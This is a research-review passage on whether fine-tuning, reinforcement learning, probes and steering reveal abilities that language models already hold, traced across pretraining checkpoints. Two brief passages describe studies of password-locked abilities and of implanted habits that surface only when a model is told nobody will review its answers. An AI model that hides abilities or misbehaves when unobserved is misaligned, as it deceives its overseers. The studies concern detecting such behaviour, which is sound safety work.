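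On tests where prompted scores did improve during pretraining, such as HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), fine-tuning hardly helped at any checkpoint, even early ones that did badly. This is weak evidence against the claim that stronger methods succeed earlier. For those tests, the researchers fine-tuned on a general collection of instructions, not on the task, so fine-tuning was not clearly the stronger method. They also used one small model and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

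### A small edit applied to successive checkpoints

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) provides a more convincing case of hidden progress. The researchers gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for the value of D. Thirteen base models could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, and solved examples in the prompt didn't extend this much. The researchers then trained a rank-8 LoRA at a single layer of Qwen3-8B, with everything else frozen. It had 65,537 trainable parameters, less than 0.01% of the model, and raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

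They applied the same training to pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and measured the longest chain each could follow with 80% accuracy.

| Pretraining tokens | Lines followed after the LoRA |
|---|---|
| 21 billion | about 1.5 |
| 84 billion | 10.2 |
| 336 billion | 23.7 |

Without the LoRA, every checkpoint stayed below two lines. The earliest checkpoint provides a control that most fine-tuning studies lack. The same training barely helped it, so the LoRA can't have supplied the whole skill to the later checkpoints. Jin and colleagues also traced the longer computation to attention heads already in the frozen model, and removing those heads did more damage than removing random ones.

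This is probably the fine-tuning result on language models closest to the image experiment, but it differs in two ways. Prompting never matched fine-tuning, at least in these checkpoints, and the hidden skill grew gradually instead of appearing suddenly. The measured program length also depended on the training. In Qwen3-8B, a LoRA trained on longer programs increased that length to 50 lines.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, compared LoRA with a more restricted method, a "shift adapter" that adds one fixed vector per layer. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen network. On checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, LoRA could get the model to produce different writing systems from early in pretraining, but the shift adapter worked only from 105 billion tokens.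 LoRA therefore gives an earlier onset for the capability, but it also has more capacity to teach the model something new.

The later onset is the better estimate of when the model itself had the ability, though a fixed shift can also teach the model something new. Gröger and colleagues found that such a shift could store an arbitrary table of word pairs, which pretraining can't have contained.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

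Reinforcement learning can improve a model early in pretraining, even though it gives the model no solutions to copy. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on checkpoints of a billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with eight solved examples in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% without any examples, and pass@32 rose as well. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

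A prompted score of 2% is no better than the 2.6% the model could get by always giving one common answer, so by that measure it had no ability. But some training runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens succeeded and others failed, depending on the random seed, and the published curves show the successful ones. In one failed run, the model learned little beyond formatting its answers correctly, which earned a small reward. One would expect success to vary with the seed if the model starts out giving very few correct answers and has to sample them during training to improve.

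This training was also extensive, with 32 sampled answers per problem and ten passes through the problems. Bansal and colleagues found that the model's pass@k before training predicted how well it would do afterwards. The gains were smaller on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased these gains substantially, while quadrupling the model's size did not. The abilities that reinforcement learning can bring out thus seem to depend on specific material in the pretraining text.

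Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of written-out search, and then trained them on puzzles by reinforcement learning. Scores on puzzles of medium difficulty followed

score = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

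where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), depends only on the pretraining loss. The second means that every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, and g is larger for models that have seen more games. The ranking of models by loss matched their ranking after reinforcement learning almost exactly, with a correlation of up to 0.99 in size. It matched their ranking before reinforcement learning less well.

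Pretraining loss helps predict what a model can be trained to do, beyond what its current score shows, but the formula includes no threshold at which the ability appears. Better-pretrained models start higher and improve faster, and reinforcement learning from weak checkpoints brought only limited gains. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

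An experiment with artificial reasoning problems suggests why a middle range of models benefits most. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled which problems appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128, by up to 42%, only on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. It did not raise pass@128 on problems that pretraining had already covered or on much harder ones. This resembles the hinge that Snell and colleagues found with fine-tuning, in that training extends an ability that is partly there but fails when too much is missing.

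### Checkpoints as stand-ins for weaker models

*EvoLM* (2025) casts doubt on the assumption, shared by all these studies, that an early checkpoint fairly represents the model's capabilities at that point in training. Checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse than models whose training was planned to end at 20 or 40 billion tokens. The likely cause is that the learning rate is still high in the middle of a run and the parameters have not yet settled. Further training at a low rate could therefore raise a checkpoint's score whatever the examples contain, and this may account for some of the improvement after fine-tuning.

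Later checkpoints aren't always better starting points either. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports, using checkpoints of three open models, that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), chat models made from late checkpoints won about half of their comparisons with one made from the final checkpoint, so the last part of pretraining did little to improve the results of this fine-tuning.

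A fair comparison would train each checkpoint further at a falling learning rate before prompting or fine-tuning it. Shen and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiment, using 5 billion extra tokens before each test. Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA's public checkpoints without this step, so their prompted scores may understate what the early models could already do.

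## How little must be added: telling elicitation from teaching

The amount that fine-tuning had to add to a model helps show whether it brought out an ability or created one, which a higher score alone does not show. A model that already has the ability to multiply should need little more than a hint about what to do, whereas a model without it must learn the whole method from the examples. Researchers have measured the amount added both by the number of trained parameters and in bits of information.

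### Training a handful of parameters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, often billions of them, which leaves plenty of room to store a new skill. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) reduced that room by training only a few randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. They then measured how much this closed the gap in scores between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the original scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned model scores 80%, a score of 50% closes half the gap.

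Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, fitted the results. One curve of this kind is

share of gap closed = 1 / (1 + (P₅₀/P)^s),

where P is the number of trained parameters, P₅₀ is the number that closes half the gap, and s sets the steepness. With the invented values P₅₀ = 100 and s = 0.64, 10 parameters close 19% of the gap, 1,000 close 81% and 10,000 close 95%. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families.

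A hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so they can't store much of a skill. However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and some of the gap may exist because the model hasn't learned the answer format, as was true for OLMo-1B.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters. Their version of LoRA can have as few as one trainable parameter. Using reinforcement learning, they brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13. Those 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That is too little space to write down a method for school mathematics, so nearly all of the method must have come from the pretrained network. Qwen2.5 was a promising candidate, though, because Yue and colleagues had already found that a base model of similar size could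 solve even its hardest GSM8K problems given enough attempts.

The number 13 depends on the training method as well as the model. Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance with supervised fine-tuning, probably because a written solution contains a lot of wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised training makes the model fit all of it.

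### Counting bits

A trained parameter may hold a lot of information or almost none, so Donoway and colleagues count bits instead of parameters. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), comes from a thought experiment about sending messages. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, called labels. Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the model.

1. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's predictions. If the model gives the right label a probability p, this takes −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of 1/4 and 0.3 bits for a probability of 0.81.
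2. Alice and Bob both train their copies on that label in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
3. They repeat this for every label, and add up the bits that Alice has sent.
4. They subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels.

As a formula,

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L is the finished model's average loss on a separate test set. The result is the information in the labels that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

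If a model trains on 100 labels and its loss falls from 2 bits per label to 0.3, the EDL depends on how quickly the loss falls. If one example is enough to reach the final loss, the first label takes 2 bits to encode and the other 99 take 0.3 each, for a total of 31.7 bits. The finished model would need 30 bits for 100 new labels, so the EDL is 1.7 bits. If the loss instead falls evenly over the whole set, the average label takes 1.15 bits, the total is 115 bits and the EDL is 85 bits. The second model therefore has to absorb 50 times as much information from the labels, although both start and finish with the same loss.

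Memorising the training set does not increase the EDL. If the labels are random choices among four options, encoding each one takes 2 bits during the first pass. Encoding a new label with the finished model still takes 2 bits, so the EDL is zero however well the model has learned the training labels.

### Few bits, or little learned

A low EDL can also mean that the model has hardly learned anything, so Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In one of their toy models, a task consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, and each example teaches one at random. The table compares a task of this kind, which has 100 pieces that each save 1.7 bits, to a task where a single example is enough.

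| Training examples | EDL per example, one example is enough | EDL per example, 100 pieces to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 200 | 0.009 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.002 bits | 0.17 bits |

With ten examples, the model that has to learn the whole task has picked up less than a tenth of it, so its EDL per example is lower than that of the model that needs only a single hint. Its EDL per example then rises until it has seen most of the task's pieces, and falls once further examples only repeat them. For the model that needs a single hint, EDL per example falls from the start. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching.

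The format of the answers can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose every label has the form "The answer is 57." A model that can't add will quickly learn the first three words, so its EDL per example may fall at first, as it would if an existing ability were being elicited, and rise only when the model starts to learn addition. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the label that contains the answer.

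In another toy model, a rule saves 1.7 bits but applies to only 1% of questions, so learning it lowers the average loss by just 0.017 bits. A model could thus learn a narrow skill from scratch with hardly any effect on its EDL. To test whether such a skill is latent, researchers would have to use examples that all require it.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these ideas on real models, using tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited a large part of the model's best performance. Reaching comparable performance by teaching took orders of magnitude more information.

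Its most useful experiment varies what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues outline what is probably the same experiment in their preview of a companion paper. They first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a task that uses the skill. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Because the task and the type of model stayed the same, this is good evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge. It doesn't show that a model with a low EDL on some other task must have learned that task in pretraining.

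Small LoRA updates start to do worse than full fine-tuning above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when they elicit an ability, and above about 1 bit per parameter when they teach one. An update with 10,000 parameters would therefore reach its threshold at about 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and 10,000 bits for teaching. This difference is hard to explain, because one would expect a parameter to hold the same amount of information in both cases. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for these thresholds open.

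### Small changes that sampling can't find

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can produce within a practical budget. They describe its possible behaviour as a landscape with four regions. Behaviour in a basin is what the model usually does, and behaviour in a tail appears only with repeated sampling. Behaviour behind a barrier requires several unlikely steps in a row, so ordinary sampling can't be relied on to find it. The last region contains behaviour the model can't produce at all. Li and Liu recognise that this region is an idealisation, because a language model gives almost any string of text some small probability.

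Their formula for reinforcement learning also explains how training can change a model's usual answer abruptly. Suppose the model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time and its most common wrong answer 50% of the time, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. After training, the right answer is 0.3 times as likely as the wrong one if β is 0.2, and 1.6 times as likely if β is 0.15. A test that takes the model's most probable answer would therefore record a failure at 0.2 and a success at 0.15.

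Li and Liu's definition can conflict with one based on bits. Imagine a model that does arithmetic only after a password of three unusual words, each of which it would write once in a thousand times. It would produce the full password once in a billion attempts, so the ability is out of reach by sampling, and Li and Liu's definition would count unlocking it as creation. A definition based on bits would count it as elicitation, because specifying the password takes only 30 bits. Elicitation seems the right label here, since the network could already do arithmetic. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation methods on models with password-protected abilities and recommended fine-tuning where possible.

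The definitions agree on the two-token openings that bring out reasoning in base models. These openings are easy to find by sampling, and choosing one from a list of 20 takes just over 4 bits of information.

### Facts a model has stored but doesn't give

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills because a researcher can make sure that training never supplies the facts being tested. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train three models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. The only feedback was whether the answer was right. They removed any test question that asked for a fact found in the training questions.

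The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. One comparison uses supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, and the other uses repeated training on the model's own correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 46.4% |
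| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 34.1% |

Across four sets of questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a relative average of 27%. The training can't have supplied the facts behind the newly correct answers, so those facts must already have been stored in the models, or the models' guesses improved. Answer format explains little of the gain, since supervised fine-tuning also teaches the format. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models raised accuracy only slightly.

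Yang and colleagues then looked at questions the models had first got wrong, sampling 128 answers to each before training. When 9 to 16 of those answers were right, reinforcement learning corrected the model's usual answer about 52% of the time, compared with about 84% when at least 65 were right. Even when none were right, it corrected 6 to 13%. The models may still have been able to produce those answers before training, because 128 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had made easier to elicit. Training made no real difference on SimpleQA, a very hard question set on which the models scored about 5% or less.

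The training questions with no right answers in 128 samples were the most valuable. They made up about 18% of the training data, and training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Different subsets may teach much the same thing, so the other questions could account for more than the remaining 17%. The models must have learned something fairly general, because the training helped with facts that appeared in none of the training questions. They may have learned which of several competing answers to trust.

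This is strong evidence for latent knowledge in finished models. It also shows that supervised fine-tuning alone can miss such knowledge, since a researcher who had tried only that method would have found little improvement on Natural Questions and might have concluded that the models didn't know the answers.

### How far to trust a small number

EDL has a similar weakness, because it depends on the training settings as well as the model. In the earlier example, one label was enough to bring the loss from 2 bits to 0.3. If the researcher instead uses a very low learning rate, the model hardly changes during the first pass, so each of the 100 labels takes 2 bits to send. Alice and Bob can then train on the same labels many more times, without sending anything else, until the loss reaches 0.3. The EDL is now 200 − 30 = 170 bits instead of 1.7, though the original model is the same.

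Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. They advise researchers to keep the method fixed when comparing models. But a learning rate that suits one model may be wrong for another, so it would probably be fairer to try several settings for each model and report the lowest EDL among the runs that perform well. EDL currently applies only to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet describe the 13-parameter result or the experiment on facts.

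Very small EDL values are also hard to measure, because the random variation in EDL grows with the square root of the number of labels. If the code length of a single label typically varies by 1 bit, the total for 100 labels varies by about 10 bits. One run could easily distinguish 1.7 bits from 85, but not from 5, so a claim about "a few bits" needs many repeated runs.

Even an accurate low bit count has more than one explanation. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of about a million variants of a network. If only one of those variants could do the task, training could find it with 20 bits, though few people would say the original network had the ability. But if a blind guess at a GSM8K answer is right one time in 32, getting 1,000 answers right by luck would take 5,000 bits, far more than the 208 that Morris and colleagues' parameters can hold. The network must therefore have contained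 real mathematical methods. Those methods could still have been half formed or poorly connected, with the added bits selecting a combination that worked. A low bit count is therefore stronger evidence that an ability was not taught from scratch than that it was already complete.

There is also no particular amount that must be added before elicitation becomes teaching. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* using hidden habits, which differ from abilities because any of the models could produce the behaviour if trained to. They gave each of five copies of Qwen3-8B a bad habit, such as failing to mention obvious dangers, that appeared only when the instructions said nobody would review the answers. Five control copies had no such habit, and ten prompting tricks failed to distinguish the two groups.

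The researchers then trained each copy on 450 open examples of the habit while updating a random 5% of the parameters. The copies with the hidden habit picked it up faster than the controls. When the researchers trained too few parameters, neither group learned anything, and when they trained too many, the controls caught up. The best range was 3 to 10% for most habits but 10 to 50% for leaving tasks unfinished. For Gemma, a model that sometimes expresses distress in long conversations, the researchers report 15 to 25% in one experiment and 5% in another. Because the range varies this much, a comparison with a suitable control is more informative than any fixed threshold. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a wrong answer.

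### From one checkpoint to the next

As of late 2026, no published study seems to track EDL through pretraining. Such a study could test the image result directly by fine-tuning every checkpoint on the same examples and recording how many bits each needed. If language models learn to add as the image networks learned to draw small blue circles, the number of bits should drop sharply at some checkpoint while prompted accuracy is still near zero. A slow decline would suggest partial teaching, as does the elbow's shift with more fine-tuning data.

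In the closest experiment, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) used reinforcement learning to train checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on artificial school arithmetic problems for 500 steps, and measured how much each checkpoint gained. They rewarded correct answers in some runs and assigned rewards at random in others. A random reward gives no information about which answers are right, so any improvement it causes must come from the model and the questions.

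After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers and giving random rewards each raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% without further training, but rewarding correct answers added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. Accuracy without further training had reflected almost none of this change. In another comparison, two checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but in their best runs with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

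The early checkpoint is a partial control for teaching, because the same training did so little for it. It might have improved so little only because it produced too few correct answers to reward, but that explanation is less convincing for the two checkpoints that started with equal accuracy.

Random rewards became effective only in mid-training, and then not consistently. Five billion tokens into that stage, they raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three. Picking the best of eight runs also requires knowing the right answers, and that choice adds at most 3 bits of information. This is too little to teach arithmetic, so the successful runs must have drawn on something the model had already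 learned.

Mao and colleagues found further signs that the difference lay in the model. When they trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical answers with identical random rewards, the mid-training checkpoint gained more. In a test on a later checkpoint, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run scored above 23% without it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have done little more than make the model answer more reliably.

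The timing is harder to interpret because the start of mid-training also brings more task-focused text, which may explain the sudden response to random rewards better than an ability that had been developing throughout pretraining. The onset also differed between tasks. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could bring the model to 97.5% on looking up invented facts but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. The apparent onset also depends on how much information the training supplies. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards already worked very well for arithmetic, but random rewards did not.

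## Reading a model's internal states during training

Fine-tuning changes the model under test, so even a gain that takes very few bits may come partly from the training. A probe does not change the model. Researchers who probe successive checkpoints usually find the relevant information well before the model uses it. But probes also succeed on untrained networks, and so far, pushing a model's internal state along the direction a probe found has not brought out an ability early.

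### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's internal state registers that a sum is correct. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand sums, such as "23 + 34 = 57" and "23 + 34 = 67", saves the internal state h at the last token of each, and labels it right or wrong. A linear probe gives each state a score,

w · h + b,

which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until correct sums tend to score above zero and wrong ones below. The researcher then tests the probe on new sums. The weights also define a direction in the space of internal states, and adding that direction to h is one way to steer the model.

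Many studies report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct sum higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe can find a right answer that the model doesn't give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it named "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so "23 + 34 = 67" counts as true. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still identified the correct answers in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the two contexts. Because the models were also trained on correct answers, the result shows that knowledge can remain readable when the output is wrong. It doesn't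 show when during training that knowledge becomes readable.

### What an untrained network already contains

An accurate probe is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. Suppose a probe has to tell whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, are equal. No weighted sum of the inputs separates the two cases, but a layer of two neurons can make them separable. One neuron outputs the sum of the inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with the signs reversed. Their outputs add up to 2 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer can always be right. A wide layer with random weights will probably contain neurons close to these two, even without any training to compare inputs.

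Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed in a simulation that a probe on an untrained network recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They then probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variation in position with the trained model and 33% with an untrained copy. Tuning the probe's settings raised the figure for the untrained copy to 66%.

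They also did the reverse, predicting the internal states from the positions. The positions accounted for 18% of the variation in the trained model's states and 2% in the untrained copy's. Training had therefore made position a much larger part of what the model represents, though still a small one. They tested only image models, but the argument about random layers also applies to language models.

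Probing studies need controls. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which looks for geometric information in language models, uses three: a probe on the raw input, a probe on a network with random weights, and a probe trained on shuffled labels, which should do no better than guessing. Claims about training depend on how much better a probe performs on a checkpoint than on the same network before training.

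A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. In the example with two inputs, the raw inputs contain everything needed to tell whether they agree, but a linear probe on them fails. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode.

### Probes just before small transformers succeed

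Jayadev Billa's *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* is the most systematic comparison of probes with behaviour. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, sorting, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and finding remainders. A task counted as learned when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. Billa trained probes at each checkpoint of the five smaller models to predict the answer's correct next token from the last layer's internal state.

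The table gives the results for the 85-million-parameter model at the last checkpoint before it learned each task, at medium difficulty.

| Task | Whole answers the model got right | Tokens the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing five digits | 0% | 77% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 88% |
| Two-digit addition | 48% | 84% |
| Remainders | 50% | 82% |
| One digit times two digits | 47% | 77% |

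The two columns measure different things, as Billa notes. The model's score counts a sum only if every token is right, while the probe's score counts each token separately. If errors in each digit are independent, 48% accuracy on whole sums corresponds to 78% per digit for three-digit sums and 69% for two-digit sums. The probe's 84% is still higher, but by far less than the gap in the table.

The parity result may not reflect any knowledge of parity. The models answer "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, so a probe that guessed the first letter and then completed the word would get about 86% of the letters right, close to the reported 88%. A model that guessed would also score about 50%, which is the threshold for counting the task as learned. Billa acknowledges a related problem with the number comparison task, where probes scored well even on random weights.

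Reversal provides the strongest evidence for hidden information. If the probe's 77% accuracy applied independently to each of five digits, the probe would get 27% of whole answers right, while the model got none right.

Even so, the table provides little evidence about timing. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps early in training, and this model learned all five tasks within the first 4,000 steps. The probes therefore measured a model that was about 100 steps from the threshold and already got nearly half the answers right on most tasks.

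### RankMe and the gap of 49,000 steps

Billa also tracked RankMe, which estimates how many directions a model's internal states spread across. The calculation takes the states for 200 examples of a task and finds the spread along each independent direction (the singular values). It divides each by the total to get shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and then computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

Four equal shares give a RankMe of 4. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, because nearly all the spread lies along one direction.

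In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task and then recovered. On remainders, it fell to about 2 in models of every size. On the three hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders), RankMe reached its lowest point before the model succeeded in all 54 combinations of task, size and random start.

That record is weak evidence that the dip predicts learning. The hard tasks are the ones that take thousands of steps to learn, so an event in the first thousand steps will nearly always come before the model learns them. Among the hard tasks, a lower dip did not predict earlier learning. Billa also froze single layers during the dip to test whether the dip caused the later learning, but the effect on timing changed with the random start.

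The longest gap was in Pythia-2.8B. Billa tested it on logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects from clues. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared.

This rests on one task, which Billa found by screening seven more benchmarks for one that the model learned late. RankMe also dipped for the seven easier tests, all within the first 256 steps. The same dip would precede any ability that appeared later in training, so the 49,000 steps mostly measure how late the model learned logical deduction and don't show that it could deduce anything at step 1,000.

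### Readable, expressed and steerable

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) separated whether a probe can read the answer, whether the model's output favours it, and whether steering along the probe's direction changes the output. A single measure of emergence would combine all three. The study covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Its four task families included questions with distracting cues and questions whose right answer conflicts with the one the model would normally favour.

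Probes separated the answers almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model size. Xun also measured how well the answers were separated by the model's output, using its raw score for the right token minus its highest raw score for any other token. The separation by this margin improved much later in training.

| Training step | Output AUROC, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
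|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 32,000 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For steering, Xun added the probe's direction to the internal state at a single place in the network and measured the average change in the margin, e. Pushes of the same length in random directions gave a baseline with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The result is

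z = (e − μ) / σ,

so a z between −2 and 2 means that the probe's direction did no more than a random one.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z fell within that range. Steering made the output worse in four combinations, all in the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. That improvement was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the range by chance, so chance is enough to explain the one improvement, but it is less likely to explain the four early declines.

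Xun preregistered two hypotheses, and the tests of both were inconclusive. Xun first tested whether the onset shifts with model size, but the estimated slope could be either positive or negative. Xun also tested whether models move steadily through a set of milestones as they train. Three sizes showed a clear trend and three did not, so there was no majority, and about a third of the individual series moved through the milestones in reverse. Xun's explanation for these results, the account with three separate measures, still needs its own test.

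The early success of the probes is also hard to interpret. The study has no checkpoint from step 0, so it can't show how much of the probes' accuracy is due to the model's training. A probe score of 0.99 at both step 1,000 and the end of training doesn't show what developed in between. For these tasks, the answer may be easy to recover from the words of the prompt.

Xun goes further and argues that the output depends less and less on the direction the probe finds. Over training, the part of the internal state along this direction grew by up to 57 times, while the effect of steering stayed below 0.11% of that part's size. But Xun steered with a push of fixed length, so the ratio of its effect to this growing part would shrink even if the output remained just as sensitive.

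### Steering and the image experiment

Steering is the closest counterpart in language models to the latent intervention of Park and colleagues, because both skip the step from prompt to internal representation. If language models developed in the same way as Park and colleagues' models, steering should start to produce right answers at a checkpoint where naive prompting still fails. In Xun's results, the model's own output improved over tens of thousands of steps, but steering along the probe's direction helped at almost no point during that period.

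This is evidence that the image result does not simply transfer, though it counts for less if the push was too weak or went in the wrong direction.

The largest effect in Xun's grid was 0.016 in the margin, which changes the odds between the right answer and its strongest alternative by 1.6%. Random pushes had similarly small effects, with a typical size ranging from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The edit may therefore have been too small to matter in any direction. Xun deliberately used a weak edit at a single place so that every model and checkpoint would receive the same treatment, and replies that stronger pushes along the same direction had no more effect. This partly answers the objection, but the finding would be more convincing if another direction steered the same checkpoints at the same strengths.

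Good evidence supports the objection about direction. A probe finds the direction that best separates two classes, but the model may use a different one. Suppose the states for right and wrong answers differ on average by 1 along each of two directions, A and B, and that the variance within each class is 9 along A and 1 along B. The best probe divides each difference by the variance, so it gives A a weight of 1/9 and B a weight of 1. Steering with these weights moves the state nine times as far along B as along A. If the later layers rely on A, most of that movement is wasted.

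Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three finished models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, Σ describes the variation within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large λ gives one close to the plain difference Δμ. To compare them fairly, they set each push to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

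In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the plain difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. A probe's direction is therefore often a poor choice for steering, but it still had some effect in these models. Using one would not by itself turn a strong effect into the absence of any effect that Xun found.

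Part of the reason seems to be that very few directions matter to the output at any moment. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) estimated that sensitivity in four finished models was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. When they restricted probes to directions the output was sensitive to, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and the probes' accuracy dropped only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

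They also found that steering mostly promotes words the model already considers likely. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the top 2.5% of tokens. Successful steering is therefore fairly good evidence that the model was already close to producing the output. Steering in any direction may fail on an early checkpoint that gives the right answer a tiny probability, and it would be hard to justify calling that checkpoint's ability hidden rather than unformed.

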